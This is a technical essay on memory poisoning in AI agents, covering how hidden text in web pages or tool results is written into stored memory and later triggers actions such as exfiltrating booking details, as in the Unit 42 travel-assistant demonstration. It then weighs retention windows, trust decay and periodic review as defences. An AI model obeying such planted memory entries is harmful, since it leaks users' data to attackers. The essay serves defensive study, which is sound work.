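# Retention windows and periodic review of agent memory as a defence against persistent injected content

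## How injected instructions enter an agent's memory and stay there

An AI agent is a large language model with access to tools, which let it do things like read web pages and email, book a flight or run code. Agent memory is information that the agent stores outside the model and retrieves in later sessions. Memory spares the user from repeating things and lets the agent build on earlier work, but it also gives an attacker somewhere to leave instructions. Text hidden in a web page or a shared document can enter memory during one session and steer the agent in a later one.

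Operators can delete stored items after a fixed time, inspect them at set intervals, or try to keep injected content out and stop data from leaving. How well these measures work depends on how text enters memory and how it is retrieved, both of which vary by product.

### How memory fills

A language model works on the text in its context window, the input it can read at one time, and keeps none of it after the session closes. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, call this text short-term memory and distinguish it from long-term memory, which sits in a separate store and outlasts the session. A larger context window helps recall within a session, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, but nothing in it carries over to the next session by itself.

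A memory entry is a single stored item. *Configure built-in strategies*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm AWS, gives everyday examples such as a shopper's favourite brands and size, the support ticket an order number belongs to, and a sentence or two on a half-hour of troubleshooting. An entry can also be a procedure, a set of steps the agent loads and follows when it meets a matching task. Dash and colleagues consider corrupting a procedure more damaging than planting a false fact, because a procedure directly governs what the agent does, while a fact only informs its reasoning.

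A memory write creates, changes or merges entries. The simplest kind is an explicit save, where someone tells the agent to remember something and it stores only that. In other writes, the model chooses what to store. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, may tell the model to save whatever seems important. When a session ends or the context window fills up, many agents summarise the conversation and keep the summary. Some agents also turn a task they have just completed into a reusable procedure without being asked.

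Much of this happens while the user isn't watching. In AgentCore, AWS's current platform for agents, a background process extracts facts and preferences from the conversation, then decides whether to add a new record or merge the information into an old one. For memory that records whole episodes, AWS's *How it works* describes a further step, in which the service writes general lessons drawn from many episodes. These lessons are derived entries, meaning entries made from other entries, as are summaries and merged facts. Microsoft, describing memory security in its Microsoft 365 products, notes that writes usually run separately from the user's own interactions, which disrupts the usual practice of keeping a human in the loop.

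The risk also depends on what the background process reads. When AgentCore extracts facts and preferences, it reads only user and assistant messages, so the raw text of a fetched web page does not go in directly. For episodes, however, AWS advises developers to include tool results to get better records, and an attacker's text would also arrive in those results.

### How memory comes back

Some systems add stored memory to the prompt in every new session. Bedrock Agents, AWS's older agent service, loads the summary of each stored session when the same user returns, according to AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*. Developers can cap the number of recent summaries that enter the prompt with a setting in AWS's *SessionSummaryConfiguration*. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session.

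Other systems retrieve an entry only when it resembles the current task. AgentCore offers a semantic search, which compares the meaning of a query with that of the stored records and returns the closest matches. OpenClaw, another agent, searches its long-term memory only when the model calls a search tool. Letta, an open-source memory system, combines the two approaches by always loading a small core memory and retrieving other entries from a larger store as needed.

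Whether an agent loads a memory entry into every session or retrieves it by search is ordinarily a design choice about cost and relevance, but it also determines how many sessions a malicious entry puts at risk. A false preference about invoices may go unretrieved in a searched store for weeks while the user asks about the calendar, whereas always-loaded memory puts the same entry in the model's context even when the user asks about the weather.

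### From a passing injection to a stored one

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the model treats them as if its user or operator had given them. This works because user requests, operator instructions, web pages and tool results all reach the model as a single sequence, whose structure doesn't reliably separate commands from material to work on.

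Memory can prolong the damage an injected instruction does. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely stating that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the forwarding rule as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context window.

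Memory poisoning is the general term for storing false or malicious content in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) explains that the attack poisons stored state, which can then influence file handling, code execution or tool use in later sessions, so the attacker does not have to seize a tool in the session where the injection happens. The content does not have to look like an instruction. Dash and colleagues' attacks include false statements phrased as useful background knowledge, which an agent may save simply because its operator told it to save useful things.

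Storing an injected instruction in memory helps the attacker in two ways. First, the hidden text has to succeed only once, when it is written to memory, whereas an ordinary injection must be in the context window each time it is to have any effect. Second, the text is separated from its origin, so the agent later retrieves it as existing knowledge. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking provenance, the record of where an entry came from and which earlier entries went into it. The model therefore has little basis for distinguishing a preference the user expressed from one a stranger wrote into a web page.

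The delay can occur before the memory write as well as after it. Microsoft describes a hypothetical assistant that processes a shared document containing hidden instructions but does not act on them at first. Days later, an unrelated message from the user triggers the instructions, and the assistant updates its memory. From then on, the attacker receives changes to the user's schedule. Someone who checked only the session in which the document was open would find the document but no unusual behaviour by the assistant.

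### The Unit 42 demonstration

In October 2025, a year after a comparable attack on ChatGPT's memory, Royce Lu and Jay Chen of Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran the whole sequence on a working agent. For *When AI Remembers Too Much*, they built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents that could book, look up and cancel trips and read outside websites. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier v1 model and used AWS's default templates for both the live conversation and the session summary. Memory was on, with a separate store for each user. Bedrock Guardrails, an optional Amazon filter that covers prompt attacks among other things, was off. Lu and Chen describe the configuration as minimally protected.

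The attacker puts up a web page, in this case a guide to national parks and their nearest airports, containing text that human visitors cannot see. The attacker then persuades the victim to give the link to the assistant, which fetches the page and answers the victim's question about it. The reply looks normal because the hidden text is written for the later step in which a model summarises the session.

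The summarization step runs when the session closes or times out. Its input includes whatever the web tool returned, which is the only part the attacker controls. In the test, the model correctly recorded the victim's goals and the assistant's actions, then added the attacker's instruction as another topic. Bedrock Agents automatically stores every topic in a summary, so the instruction was written to memory without anyone approving it.

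Several days later, the victim returned to book a flight. Bedrock Agents placed the stored summary among the new session's system instructions, where text has a strong influence on the model. The assistant made a plan that included the attacker's steps alongside the booking steps. It booked the flight and the victim saw a normal confirmation, but the assistant also exfiltrated the booking details, using the tool that had fetched the park guide to send them to an unauthorised outside server.

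Lu and Chen write that this is "not a vulnerability in the Amazon Bedrock platform" but a case of prompt injection, which remains unsolved for language models in general. Amazon answered that Guardrails protects against it. Their test shows that the full chain can run on default templates, but it gives no success rate and covers only one model with the filter off. The attack also needs a victim willing to pass on a link. AWS has since renamed the product Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on July 30, 2026, though existing agents keep running (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*). The design that Lu and Chen exploited is therefore still in use, but a new customer would start on AgentCore.

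### How often a stored instruction acts

Larger tests are needed to measure how often these attacks succeed. Yang and colleagues tested five open-source memory systems over 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks, with one session per task. The attacker poisoned a single tool result in the first session and did nothing afterwards. They measured separately whether the memory system stored the content, whether the content came back in later sessions, and whether the agent then did what the attacker wanted. The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with a payload they had not tuned to the memory system.

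| Memory system | Content stored (share of runs) | Content came back (share of later tasks) | Agent acted, when it came back | Agent acted (share of all later tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

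Storage rarely kept the injected content out, except in Mem0. Yang and colleagues suggest that Mem0 may remove some of it by extracting short facts from a session. Most of the remaining difference comes from retrieval. In one Graphiti run they inspected, the store held the injected text word for word, but the search returned only extracted relations between people and things, which did not include it.

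The last column is the product of the two before it, which suggests a simple way to estimate exposure. Suppose a user holds *n* sessions while a bad entry is in memory. Let *r* be the share of those sessions in which the entry reaches the model, and *a* the share of these in which the agent acts on it. The expected number of sessions that go wrong is then *n* × *r* × *a*. For an entry that is always loaded, *r* is 1, so with *a* at 23.5% and twenty sessions, the expected number is 4.7. With Graphiti's retrieval rate, it is about 1.6. Deleting entries sooner lowers *n* but doesn't change *r* or *a*.

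Dash and colleagues compared HERMES, which always loads its memory, with OpenClaw, which searches its memory on demand. Once a malicious entry was in memory, it influenced the follow-up session in 64.70% of cases on HERMES and 17.40% on OpenClaw. The loading method may not explain the whole gap, since the agents differ in other ways, and the comparison used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B. The follow-up question was always on a topic related to the entry, so a searched memory would presumably retrieve the entry less often in everyday use, where many questions are unrelated. Malicious content also reached memory more often on HERMES, in 66.67% of test cases against 34.25% on OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute this to HERMES's more permissive policy on what to save and its low threshold for summarising.

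Injected instructions lose influence over time in some memory designs but hardly at all in others. When Yang and colleagues extended the sequences to as many as 60 sessions of mixed work, the agents using A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora acted on the injected instructions less and less often. With Letta, the rate stayed at around 15% even more than thirty sessions after the injection, which fits its always-loaded core memory. But an entry has to get into core memory first, and a full memory can keep it out. When the store already held about fifty ordinary conversations, the injected instructions reappeared in only 7.9% of later tasks with Letta, and the agent never acted on them.

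The figures in the table come from an untuned payload, which a determined attacker would refine. After Yang and colleagues had another model refine the payload for each memory system, the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted rose in all five, to between 9% for Graphiti and 46% for Letta. With the refined payload, the agent's behaviour in the first session was also a poor predictor of its later behaviour. The agent using Mem0 did what the attacker wanted in the first session in 9.7% of runs, but did so at least once in a later session in 39.8% of runs.

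Injected content can also spread to other memory entries. When an agent acts on a poisoned entry, it leaves a record that the memory system may save as a new entry or merge into an old one. With the untuned payload, 18% to 40% of the sessions in which poisoned content came back, depending on the system, involved at least one entry that had picked it up after the original write. With the refined payload, the range was 37% to 63%. Dash and colleagues believe learned procedures can take this further, because an agent that revises its own procedures treats every step that ran without an error as sound and builds later versions around it.

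### Where a defender can act

The operator of the travel assistant can intervene at three stages. Before the entry is written, the operator can block the page, filter its text or restrict what a summary may contain. During the long period when the entry is stored but unused, the operator can delete or inspect it. When the agent retrieves the entry, the operator can check it again before the model sees it, or limit where the agent may send data.

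Scheduled deletion limits how long injected instructions can stay in memory. It sets a retention window, the longest time an entry may be kept before the system deletes it. In the Unit 42 test, the victim returned after several days. If the summary had expired by then, the flight details would not have leaked, even if nobody had noticed the attack.

Periodic review, in which people or software inspect stored entries at set intervals, covers the same period but tries to remove only bad content. In this case, a reviewer could have found readable text in a travel summary about a topic unrelated to the user's travel. Reviewers can also check the log of memory writes, which shows when an entry appeared and, if the operator recorded it, where it came from.

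Supporters of prevention argue that once the booking details had reached the outside server, neither deleting nor inspecting memory entries could bring them back. They would therefore focus defences on the points before an entry is written and when it is used. They can accept that cleanup shortens an attack and still doubt that it should come first. The disagreement is largely about whether deleting an entry removes its content, since memory systems readily copy and merge entries, and how much an agent loses by forgetting early.

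## The case for deleting memory on a schedule

Unlike a filter or a reviewer, a retention window can remove a malicious entry without first identifying it as malicious, because it needs only the entry's date. It would delete the instruction in the Unit 42 travel summary, or the plausible false statements that Dash and colleagues planted, once they reached the age limit, even if nobody had suspected them. It would also delete everything else of the same age.

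An attacker can also mislead a detector through the wording of an entry, because the detector has to read the entry to judge whether it is trustworthy. Expiry only compares two dates, so the wording can't change the result. It therefore works equally well against kinds of attack that nobody has described yet. An operator can easily verify that expiry works by planting a harmless test entry and looking for it after the due date.

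A retention window limits the delay between an injection and its effect. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, describes an injection in February that does its damage in April, after the attacker has left. He adds that an operator must know the incident began months ago to tell how far it reached. If every entry expires after 30 days, nothing written in February can steer the agent in April. Deletion also leaves less data for a hijacked agent to leak. Lin and colleagues warn that sensitive content can accumulate in memory indefinitely without automatic expiry or a way for users to delete entries.

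Expiry can be useful without stopping every attack. Other defences reduce the number of bad entries that get into memory, and expiry limits how long the missed ones last, provided that deletion really removes the content. How much expiry helps depends on when the retention period starts and what can reset it.

### How entries expire

A fixed lifetime is counted from when text is written, and nothing resets it. Treasure Data's *Chat Data Retention Policy* applies this rule to chat history on the company's agent platform. It counts from the day a chat began, not from its last message, so a message sent on day 27 of a chat with a 28-day window lasts one day. This is the safer error for a defender, because text may last less than the window but never more.

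Some memory systems restart an entry's lifetime whenever the agent reads it. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, does this by default once a developer sets a lifetime. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, says in its configuration guide that fetching an item or returning it in a search resets the timer. Developers can change a setting so that only a new write resets it.

Some stores delete old entries only to make room for new ones. The cap on recent sessions in Bedrock Agents works this way, since AWS's *Enable agent memory* describes it as the maximum number to store and uses five in its example. How long a planted summary lasts then depends on how often the user returns. With a cap of five, someone who opens five sessions a day pushes the summary out in about a day, while someone who opens one a week keeps it for more than a month. Both have it in memory for about five sessions.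 A cap therefore directly limits how many sessions are exposed to the summary, but a store too large to fill up never deletes anything.

With gradual down-weighting, the retrieval system keeps every entry but ranks it lower as it ages, so newer or recently confirmed entries reach the model first. Schneider recommends this but warns that an attacker can exploit it by planting a new entry, which will briefly outrank older, legitimate ones. He would combine it with trust scores and checks on the source.

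A purge empties the store, or a whole class of entries, on a set date or after an incident. AWS lets developers of Bedrock Agents delete every stored session at any time. By contrast, the repository-level off switch for memory that GitHub (2026) added to its coding assistant, Copilot, stops the assistant from storing or reading facts about a repository but leaves existing facts in place. An operator who introduces a retention window may also need a purge, because a new rule doesn't always apply to old data. In LangGraph, for example, a new deletion policy for saved conversations does not apply to those that already exist.

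An entry's lifetime can also depend on its source. An operator might keep what the user typed for six months and anything drawn from a web page for a day. Text that an outsider could have written then expires soonest, while most of the user's own preferences last longer. This approach requires a reliable source label on every entry. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces metadata for long-term memory* (2026) introduced up to ten indexed labels for filtering records, and one of them could hold the source for a deletion job to filter by.

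### Current settings and guidance

Default lifetimes vary from about two weeks to no limit at all, sometimes within one product.

| Product | What expires | Default lifetime | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Agents Classic | Session summaries | 30 days | 1 to 365 days |
| AgentCore | Raw conversation events | Developer must choose | 1 to 365 days |
| AgentCore | Extracted long-term records | No built-in expiry | Operator builds a deletion job |
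| GitHub Copilot | Facts and preferences | 28 days without use | Users and owners can delete entries by hand |
| LangGraph | Items in the long-term store | No expiry | Any number of minutes |
| kagent | Memories | 15 days | Any number of days |
| Treasure Data | Chat history | 28 days | 14, 28 or 60 days |

The two AgentCore rows are easy to confuse. AWS's *Memory*, a page of the API reference, requires an expiry for raw events, and AWS's deployment library defaults to 90 days. AWS explains that AgentCore saves the facts and preferences it extracts from those events as separate long-term records, so the event expiry does not cover them. HKU SPACE's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, a Hong Kong college's repost of an AWS tutorial, confirms that the service does not delete these records automatically. An operator who sets event expiry to seven days could easily believe that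 the agent forgets after a week, but the extracted records stay until someone removes them. Bedrock Agents, the older product, is safer by default on this point because it deletes its summaries after 30 days unless the developer chooses otherwise.

The tutorial fills the gap with a nightly job that deletes records more than 90 days old. For production, it suggests keeping summaries for 30 to 60 days, facts and preferences for 6 to 12 months, and procedures possibly forever. These suggestions are based on how long each kind of entry stays useful. A defender would worry most about procedures that never expire, because of the damage a planted one can do.

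GitHub describes Copilot's expiry rule in two different ways. In its January announcement, GitHub (2026) says that memories expire automatically after 28 days. According to its current documentation, an entry expires after 28 days without use, and the timer may reset when Copilot validates the entry and uses it. Both sources give stale information as the reason for expiry. kagent, a framework for running agents, has the shortest default in the table. In LangGraph's underlying store, expiry and the periodic sweep that deletes expired items are both off by default, according to LangChain, so a developer who uses the store directly has to turn on both.

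Among security guidance, *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, from the American research institute RAND, comes closest to recommending scheduled deletion. It advises operators to disable, encrypt or purge stored memory once they no longer need it, and links this control to both prompt injection and data leaks. One benefit it names is that the agent can't reuse tool outputs from earlier sessions. The attacker got into the Unit 42 travel assistant through a tool output. Because deletion depends on whether the data is still needed, here too nobody has to suspect an entry before deleting it.

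OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes memory and context poisoning (ASI06) in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry writes that the core problem is agents carrying untrusted input forward. The example given is MemoryTrap, a vulnerability Cisco found in the coding agent Claude Code that could turn a routine developer workflow into a persistent prompt injection. *OWASP ASI06*, an account of the risk by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists the decay of unverified memory entries as one part of an effective defence, along with checks on writes, separate memory for each user, provenance scores and human review of risky retrievals.

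RAND names no interval, so an operator who follows its advice still has to choose a number of days.

### How much exposure a shorter lifetime removes

The previous section's estimate of how many sessions go wrong also gives a rule about time. Let *s* be the number of sessions a day and *T* the entry's lifetime in days. Let *p*, the earlier *r* × *a*, be the probability that a session activates the entry. The number of sessions *n* is then *sT*, and the expected number of activations is *spT*.

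If sessions start at random times and each activates the entry independently of the others, the number of activations follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of no activation is then exp(−*spT*), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−*spT*).

The table shows this for one session a day, using illustrative inputs. Each cell gives the chance of at least one activation, followed by the expected number of activations.

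| Probability that a session activates the entry | 30 days | 7 days | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% (1.5) | 30% (0.35) | 5% (0.05) |
| 20% | 99.8% (6) | 75% (1.4) | 18% (0.2) |
| 100% | over 99.9% (30) | over 99% (7) | 63% (1) |

The middle row is close to the *MemoryDojo* results for A-MEM and Memora with the untuned payload. The bottom row is the worst case, in which memory enters every session, as in Bedrock Agents, and the agent always obeys. Its one-day figure is 63% because a user who averages one session a day has no session on some days.

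Shortening the window works very well when an entry seldom activates. Going from 30 days to 7 cuts the chance of any harm from 78% to 30%, and a one-day window nearly removes it. When activation is likely, the same change barely affects the chance of at least one activation, although it still reduces the expected number by more than three quarters. The expected number matters more if the agent forwards every new invoice to a stranger, because each week of earlier deletion saves some invoices, but the chance of at least one activation matters more if the agent leaks a password, because the first leak causes most of the damage.

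An operator can also use the formula to set the lifetime. To keep the chance of any activation at or below *q*, the lifetime must be no longer than −ln(1 − *q*)/(*sp*). With one session a day and a target of 10%, that allows about two days at *p* = 0.05, thirteen hours at 0.2 and two and a half hours at 1. Ten sessions a day would divide these limits by ten. The default lifetimes of 15 to 30 days are much longer and leave a chance of 53% to 78% even at *p* = 0.05, so they mostly limit repeat activations. An operator who also wants to prevent the first activation has to lower *p*, for instance by retrieving entries only when they are relevant, because the chance depends on the product of *p* and *T*.

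Real activations are clustered rather than independent. A user who asks about invoices on Monday is likely to ask again on Tuesday and may then leave the subject for weeks. For the same average number of activations, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one. But an attacker raises *p* by planting content that fits common tasks. Deletion jobs also add some delay. If a job runs once a night, entries with a one-day lifetime last between one and two days.

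### Lifetimes renewed by use

Lin and colleagues note that retention based on how often or how recently the agent used an entry may keep adversarial entries while discarding legitimate ones. Under such a rule, the agent renews a malicious entry every time it acts on it. An often-used malicious entry about invoices would outlast a genuine preference that the user needs once a year, at tax time.

If every activation restarts the retention period, the entry lapses only after *T* days in a row without an activation, which happens with probability exp(−*spT*) after each restart. The expected number of activations before the entry lapses then rises from *spT*, as given by the exposure formula, to exp(*spT*) − 1. With one session a day and *p* = 0.05, renewal raises the expected number only from 0.35 to 0.42 for a 7-day lifetime, but from 1.5 to 3.5 for a 30-day lifetime. At *p* = 0.2 and 30 days,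 the number rises from 6 to about 400, which makes the entry practically permanent.

Retrievals that the agent does not act on make this worse, because under a default like LangGraph's they also reset the timer. If an agent loads all its memory into every session and the store counts each load as a read, nothing expires while the user stays active.

Scores that reward use have the same weakness. The AgentCore tutorial adds up three terms to decide which records to keep:

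score = 0.4 · exp(−0.0268 · *c*) + 0.35 · exp(−0.0268 · *u*) + 0.25 · min(*n*/50, 1)

Here *c* is the number of days since the system created the record, *u* the days since the agent last read it, and *n* the number of reads so far. The system flags a record for merging or deletion when its score falls below 0.3. A record the agent never reads again reaches that point after about 34 days, if *u* starts at creation. A record the agent reads every day scores at least 0.6 after fifty reads, however old it gets, so the score alone would never remove it. The tutorial avoids this by first running its 90-day limit, which applies regardless of use.

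GitHub ties renewal to a check. Copilot stores each fact about a repository with citations to the code that supports it, and checks those citations against the current branch before using the fact. A planted claim that the code doesn't support should fail this check and so not be renewed for another 28 days. User preferences get weaker protection, because Copilot relies on its "best judgment" about whether they still apply. A hard limit counted from the date of the write would cover both cases. It could be combined with the renewable limit, so that unused entries are deleted early and even heavily used ones are eventually deleted.

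### Age-weighted trust

Down-weighting by age is meant to be a gentler alternative to deletion. Old entries would gradually lose influence, so a poisoned store would recover without anyone identifying the poisoned entries. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangedi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) set out to test this on an agent that answers questions about hospital records and has one memory shared by all staff. Their attacker is an ordinary user who plants entries by asking questions, rather than someone who hides text in a web page, but the defence acts on the stored entries in either case.

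A guard model and pattern checks give each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1. The system stores only entries with a high enough score. When the agent later looks for examples, the system lowers each score according to the entry's age and leaves out entries whose scores fall below a threshold. Devarangedi Sunil and colleagues predicted that attacks would succeed less often as the malicious entries aged.

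Devarangedi Sunil and colleagues tested their defence in two runs, neither of which provides evidence that age-weighting cleans a store. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the defence rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, so there was nothing in memory to age. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were malicious. In a simulated retrieval with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed none of the 82. The researchers conclude that filtering at retrieval fails once a malicious entry is highly trusted. Both models are old by now, and a current one might score entries better.

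Scores like these add nothing to plain expiry. If trust starts at *t* and decays exponentially at rate λ, it falls below a threshold θ after ln(*t*/θ)/λ days, so each entry has a fixed lifetime that depends on its starting score. With trust halving every 30 days and a threshold of 0.5, an entry that starts at 1.0 lasts 30 days, and one that starts at 0.6 lasts about 8. In the Gemini run, the malicious and harmless entries all started at 1.0, so they would have lapsed together.

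An entry's starting trust score has to come from something the attacker does not control. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) finds that attackers can manipulate trust inferred from content, since an injection that sounds confident earns a high score. It proposes using the lower of a source score and a content score, and carrying that limit over when a trusted component such as a summariser processes the text. Persuasive wording then cannot raise an entry's trust above its source's score. The same reasoning supports deleting entries from web pages and strangers' emails sooner, whatever they contain.

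Devarangedi Sunil and colleagues also found evidence against full purges. When memory started empty, their attack succeeded in 62% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When it started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to about 7% and zero. The legitimate entries competed with the malicious ones for retrieval and gave the model correct examples to follow. A purge removes that competition, so the first thing an attacker plants afterwards may have more influence than it would in a well-filled store. The test covered a single pair of patients and used a simple character-matching search, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. The result still gives operators a reason to stagger expiry rather than empty everything at once, or to restore verified entries right after a purge.

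### When a rewrite restarts the clock

A fixed lifetime starts when a record is written, so a memory system that rewrites old records can restart it. In the AgentCore tutorial, a model merges low-scoring records into a new one and the system deletes the originals. The nightly job judges age by creation date, so the merged record presumably gets a fresh 90 days. By the calculation above, an unread record becomes a candidate for merging after about 34 days, well before its 90-day limit. If the model copies a planted instruction into the merged text, the instruction remains past its original deadline without any effort by the attacker. The tutorial calls for content filters and for checks that merged text stays faithful to its sources. Only the filters could help here, since a faithful summary of a planted instruction would pass the second check.

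Attackers can also aim for this effect. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that newer text displaced ordinary injected text from a memory that held only recent material, but injected text that caused itself to be rewritten each round lasted the whole test. Their result for searched memory is less worrying in practice because, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), that attack needs the agent to store the same content hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

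A short retention window can still help when every copy of the injected content starts a new retention period. Suppose each copy produces *k* further copies a day and lasts *T* days, so it leaves *kT* copies on average. If *kT* is below 1, the content eventually dies out, and if it is above 1, the content can persist indefinitely. At an illustrative *k* of 0.05, a 30-day lifetime gives 1.5 and a 7-day lifetime gives 0.35, so the shorter window ends an accidental chain of rewrites that the longer one could sustain. But if the content gets itself copied in every session and there is one session a day, *k* is about 1, and only a lifetime of less than a day would end it.

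Defenders of expiry can answer by counting age from the original source. A summary made today from a web page that the agent read three weeks ago would then be three weeks old, and a merged entry would take the earliest expiry date among the entries it came from. An attacker could not extend an entry's life by having it rewritten. The date would have to survive every later step, and it should not come from a model, which would infer it from text that the attacker may have written. AgentCore can now carry such a date. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026) describes labels that the developer's application sets and that extraction and merging leave unchanged. Before June 2026, a model inferred all such labels on long-term records.

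With inherited dates, a preference that the user stated yesterday would expire early if the system had merged it with an old note from a website. Operators can avoid most of these early expiries by never merging entries from trusted sources with entries from untrusted ones, which also keeps source-based lifetimes workable.

Inheritance fails if the agent goes back to the attacker's page, because the new entry then has a new source with today's date. To close that gap, the system would have to record when it first took in material from each outside site and count the retention window from that day, or refuse to store anything from that site again without approval.

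## The case for reviewing stored memory at set intervals

A retention window deletes a user's real preferences along with any malicious entry of the same age. Periodic review is meant to remove only the malicious entry. When that works, the agent stays useful, and the remaining entries offer some protection because the agent may retrieve them instead of planted ones, as in the hospital-records test by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues.

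Review also covers entries that may never expire, such as learned procedures that an operator keeps indefinitely or malicious entries that frequent use can keep renewing. Reviewers can also check for attacks that were described after an entry was stored. For example, a June review can look for a sentence that passed a filter in March but matches an attack researchers described in May.

In some systems, operators have little choice but to check stored memory after the conversation. *Hidden in Memory* points out that separate memory managers such as Mem0 select what to keep in a later step that a defence running during the conversation can't reach. Operators also can't assume that a strong model will refuse to store planted content, since the attacks in the same study got GPT-5.5 to store it in up to 99.8% of cases.

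### One review from start to finish

Suppose the operator of the Unit 42 travel assistant reviews its memory once a week. The reviewer starts by listing every entry, including summaries, extracted facts and learned procedures. This works only if people or software can read the entries. Lin and colleagues note that an auditor can compare a text summary with its sources, but one recent system stores its memory as a matrix of numbers. Correcting a fact in that matrix requires evidence of which updates produced the fact.

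Next, the reviewer compares the list with the last approved snapshot, a copy of the store saved at the end of the previous review, and reads only the new and changed entries. Changed entries matter because a write can add injected content to an old entry. For this reason, Yang and colleagues count both new and changed entries when they compare a store before and after an attack. They also record whether the injected text survived word for word, in paraphrase, or only in part. A plain text search for a known attack would find only the word-for-word copies.

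The reviewer then checks where each entry came from. For the travel assistant, a good log would show that the odd topic appeared in a session where the agent fetched an outside page, and that the user never mentioned it. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) explains that cryptographic signatures on entries expose unsigned writes, but not a malicious rule that the agent read in a document and saved through its own authorised route. The signature on such an entry is genuine, so the reviewer also needs to know the original source. Lin and colleagues recommend that the record identify the first write and every earlier version the entry depends on.

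Many malicious entries don't read like commands. The attacks in *Hidden in Memory* plant false statements about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a habit of uploading exported files to a certain address. It helps to ask what the agent would do differently if it believed the entry. If it believed the brand preference, it would change a recommendation, but if it believed the upload habit, it would send files to a stranger. Any entry that would make the agent send data out, spend money or widen its own permissions should be checked directly with the user.

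Sometimes the right correction is to edit a note. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which an agent's notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agent rely on the claim less in later sessions.

The reviewer moves suspicious entries into quarantine, where investigators can read them but the agent can't retrieve them, and deletes any that turn out to be malicious. Finally, the reviewer reruns a set of tasks to check that the bad behaviour has stopped and that ordinary work still succeeds, then saves the cleaned store as the next approved snapshot. Rolling back to the previous snapshot would be quicker but would lose every genuine entry made since.

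### Who should do the reviewing

Users are best placed to say whether a stored preference is really theirs. Microsoft (2026) shows Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory as a list of saved facts, and uses a fictional website to demonstrate how a planted entry looks there. A "summarise" button on the site opens an AI assistant with a request already filled in. Afterwards, the assistant's stored memories list the site as a trusted source. A user who never said so could easily spot the entry.

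This kind of planting is already common as a form of marketing. Windows Central's *Microsoft warns attackers can secretly manipulate AI recommendations* reports that Microsoft found more than 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies in 60 days and advises users to check saved memory regularly and remove anything unfamiliar. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* adds that users can clear memory periodically after interacting with questionable links.

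The advice depends on people opening a settings page they otherwise have little reason to visit, and the page may not cover everything. Microsoft says completely removing something Copilot has remembered takes two steps, the first of which is deleting the saved memory.

Security staff can see patterns that no single user can, such as the same unusual preference appearing in forty employees' memories after they all opened one document. They can usually read the write log too. But they can't tell whether a particular employee prefers aisle seats, and reading everyone's stored memories intrudes on their privacy. The workload is also large. If 500 employees each gain ten entries a week and a reviewer spends twenty seconds on each entry, the weekly review takes about 28 hours.

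A model can read all 5,000 entries overnight, and some evidence suggests it would catch a good share of the bad ones. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 1,227 test cases on ten models. Without a defence, the agents gave the answer the attacker wanted in 62.6% of cases. When a model judged each entry before storage, that figure fell to 17.8%, while accuracy on clean tasks fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%. A scheduled reviewer would read the same text later and could compare it with the rest of the store. However, an attacker can tailor the text to fool the reviewing model as well as the agent.

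It therefore makes sense to have a model read every entry, send those that could cause outside actions to security staff, and ask users to confirm preferences. This may still produce many false alarms because malicious entries are rare. Suppose one new entry in 1,000 is malicious, and the model catches 90% of bad entries and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. It will flag about twenty good entries for every bad one. If the system deleted all flagged entries automatically, the agent would steadily lose useful memories, which review should avoid. Quarantining flagged entries instead lets a person restore the good ones.

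### How long a bad entry survives

Let *R* be the number of days between reviews and *d* the probability that a review catches a given bad entry. The attacker's write can fall anywhere between two reviews, so the first review comes *R*/2 days later on average. If each review independently has the same chance of success, catching the entry takes 1/*d* reviews on average, which adds 1/*d* − 1 full intervals after the first one. The average delay before removal is therefore

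*R*/2 + *R*(1/*d* − 1) = *R*(1/*d* − 1/2)

A monthly review that catches half of the bad entries (*R* = 30, *d* = 0.5) leaves each one in place for 45 days on average. A weekly review that catches 90% (*R* = 7, *d* = 0.9) reduces that average to about 4.3 days. With one session a day and a 20% chance that a session activates the entry, the expected number of activations falls from nine to about 0.9.

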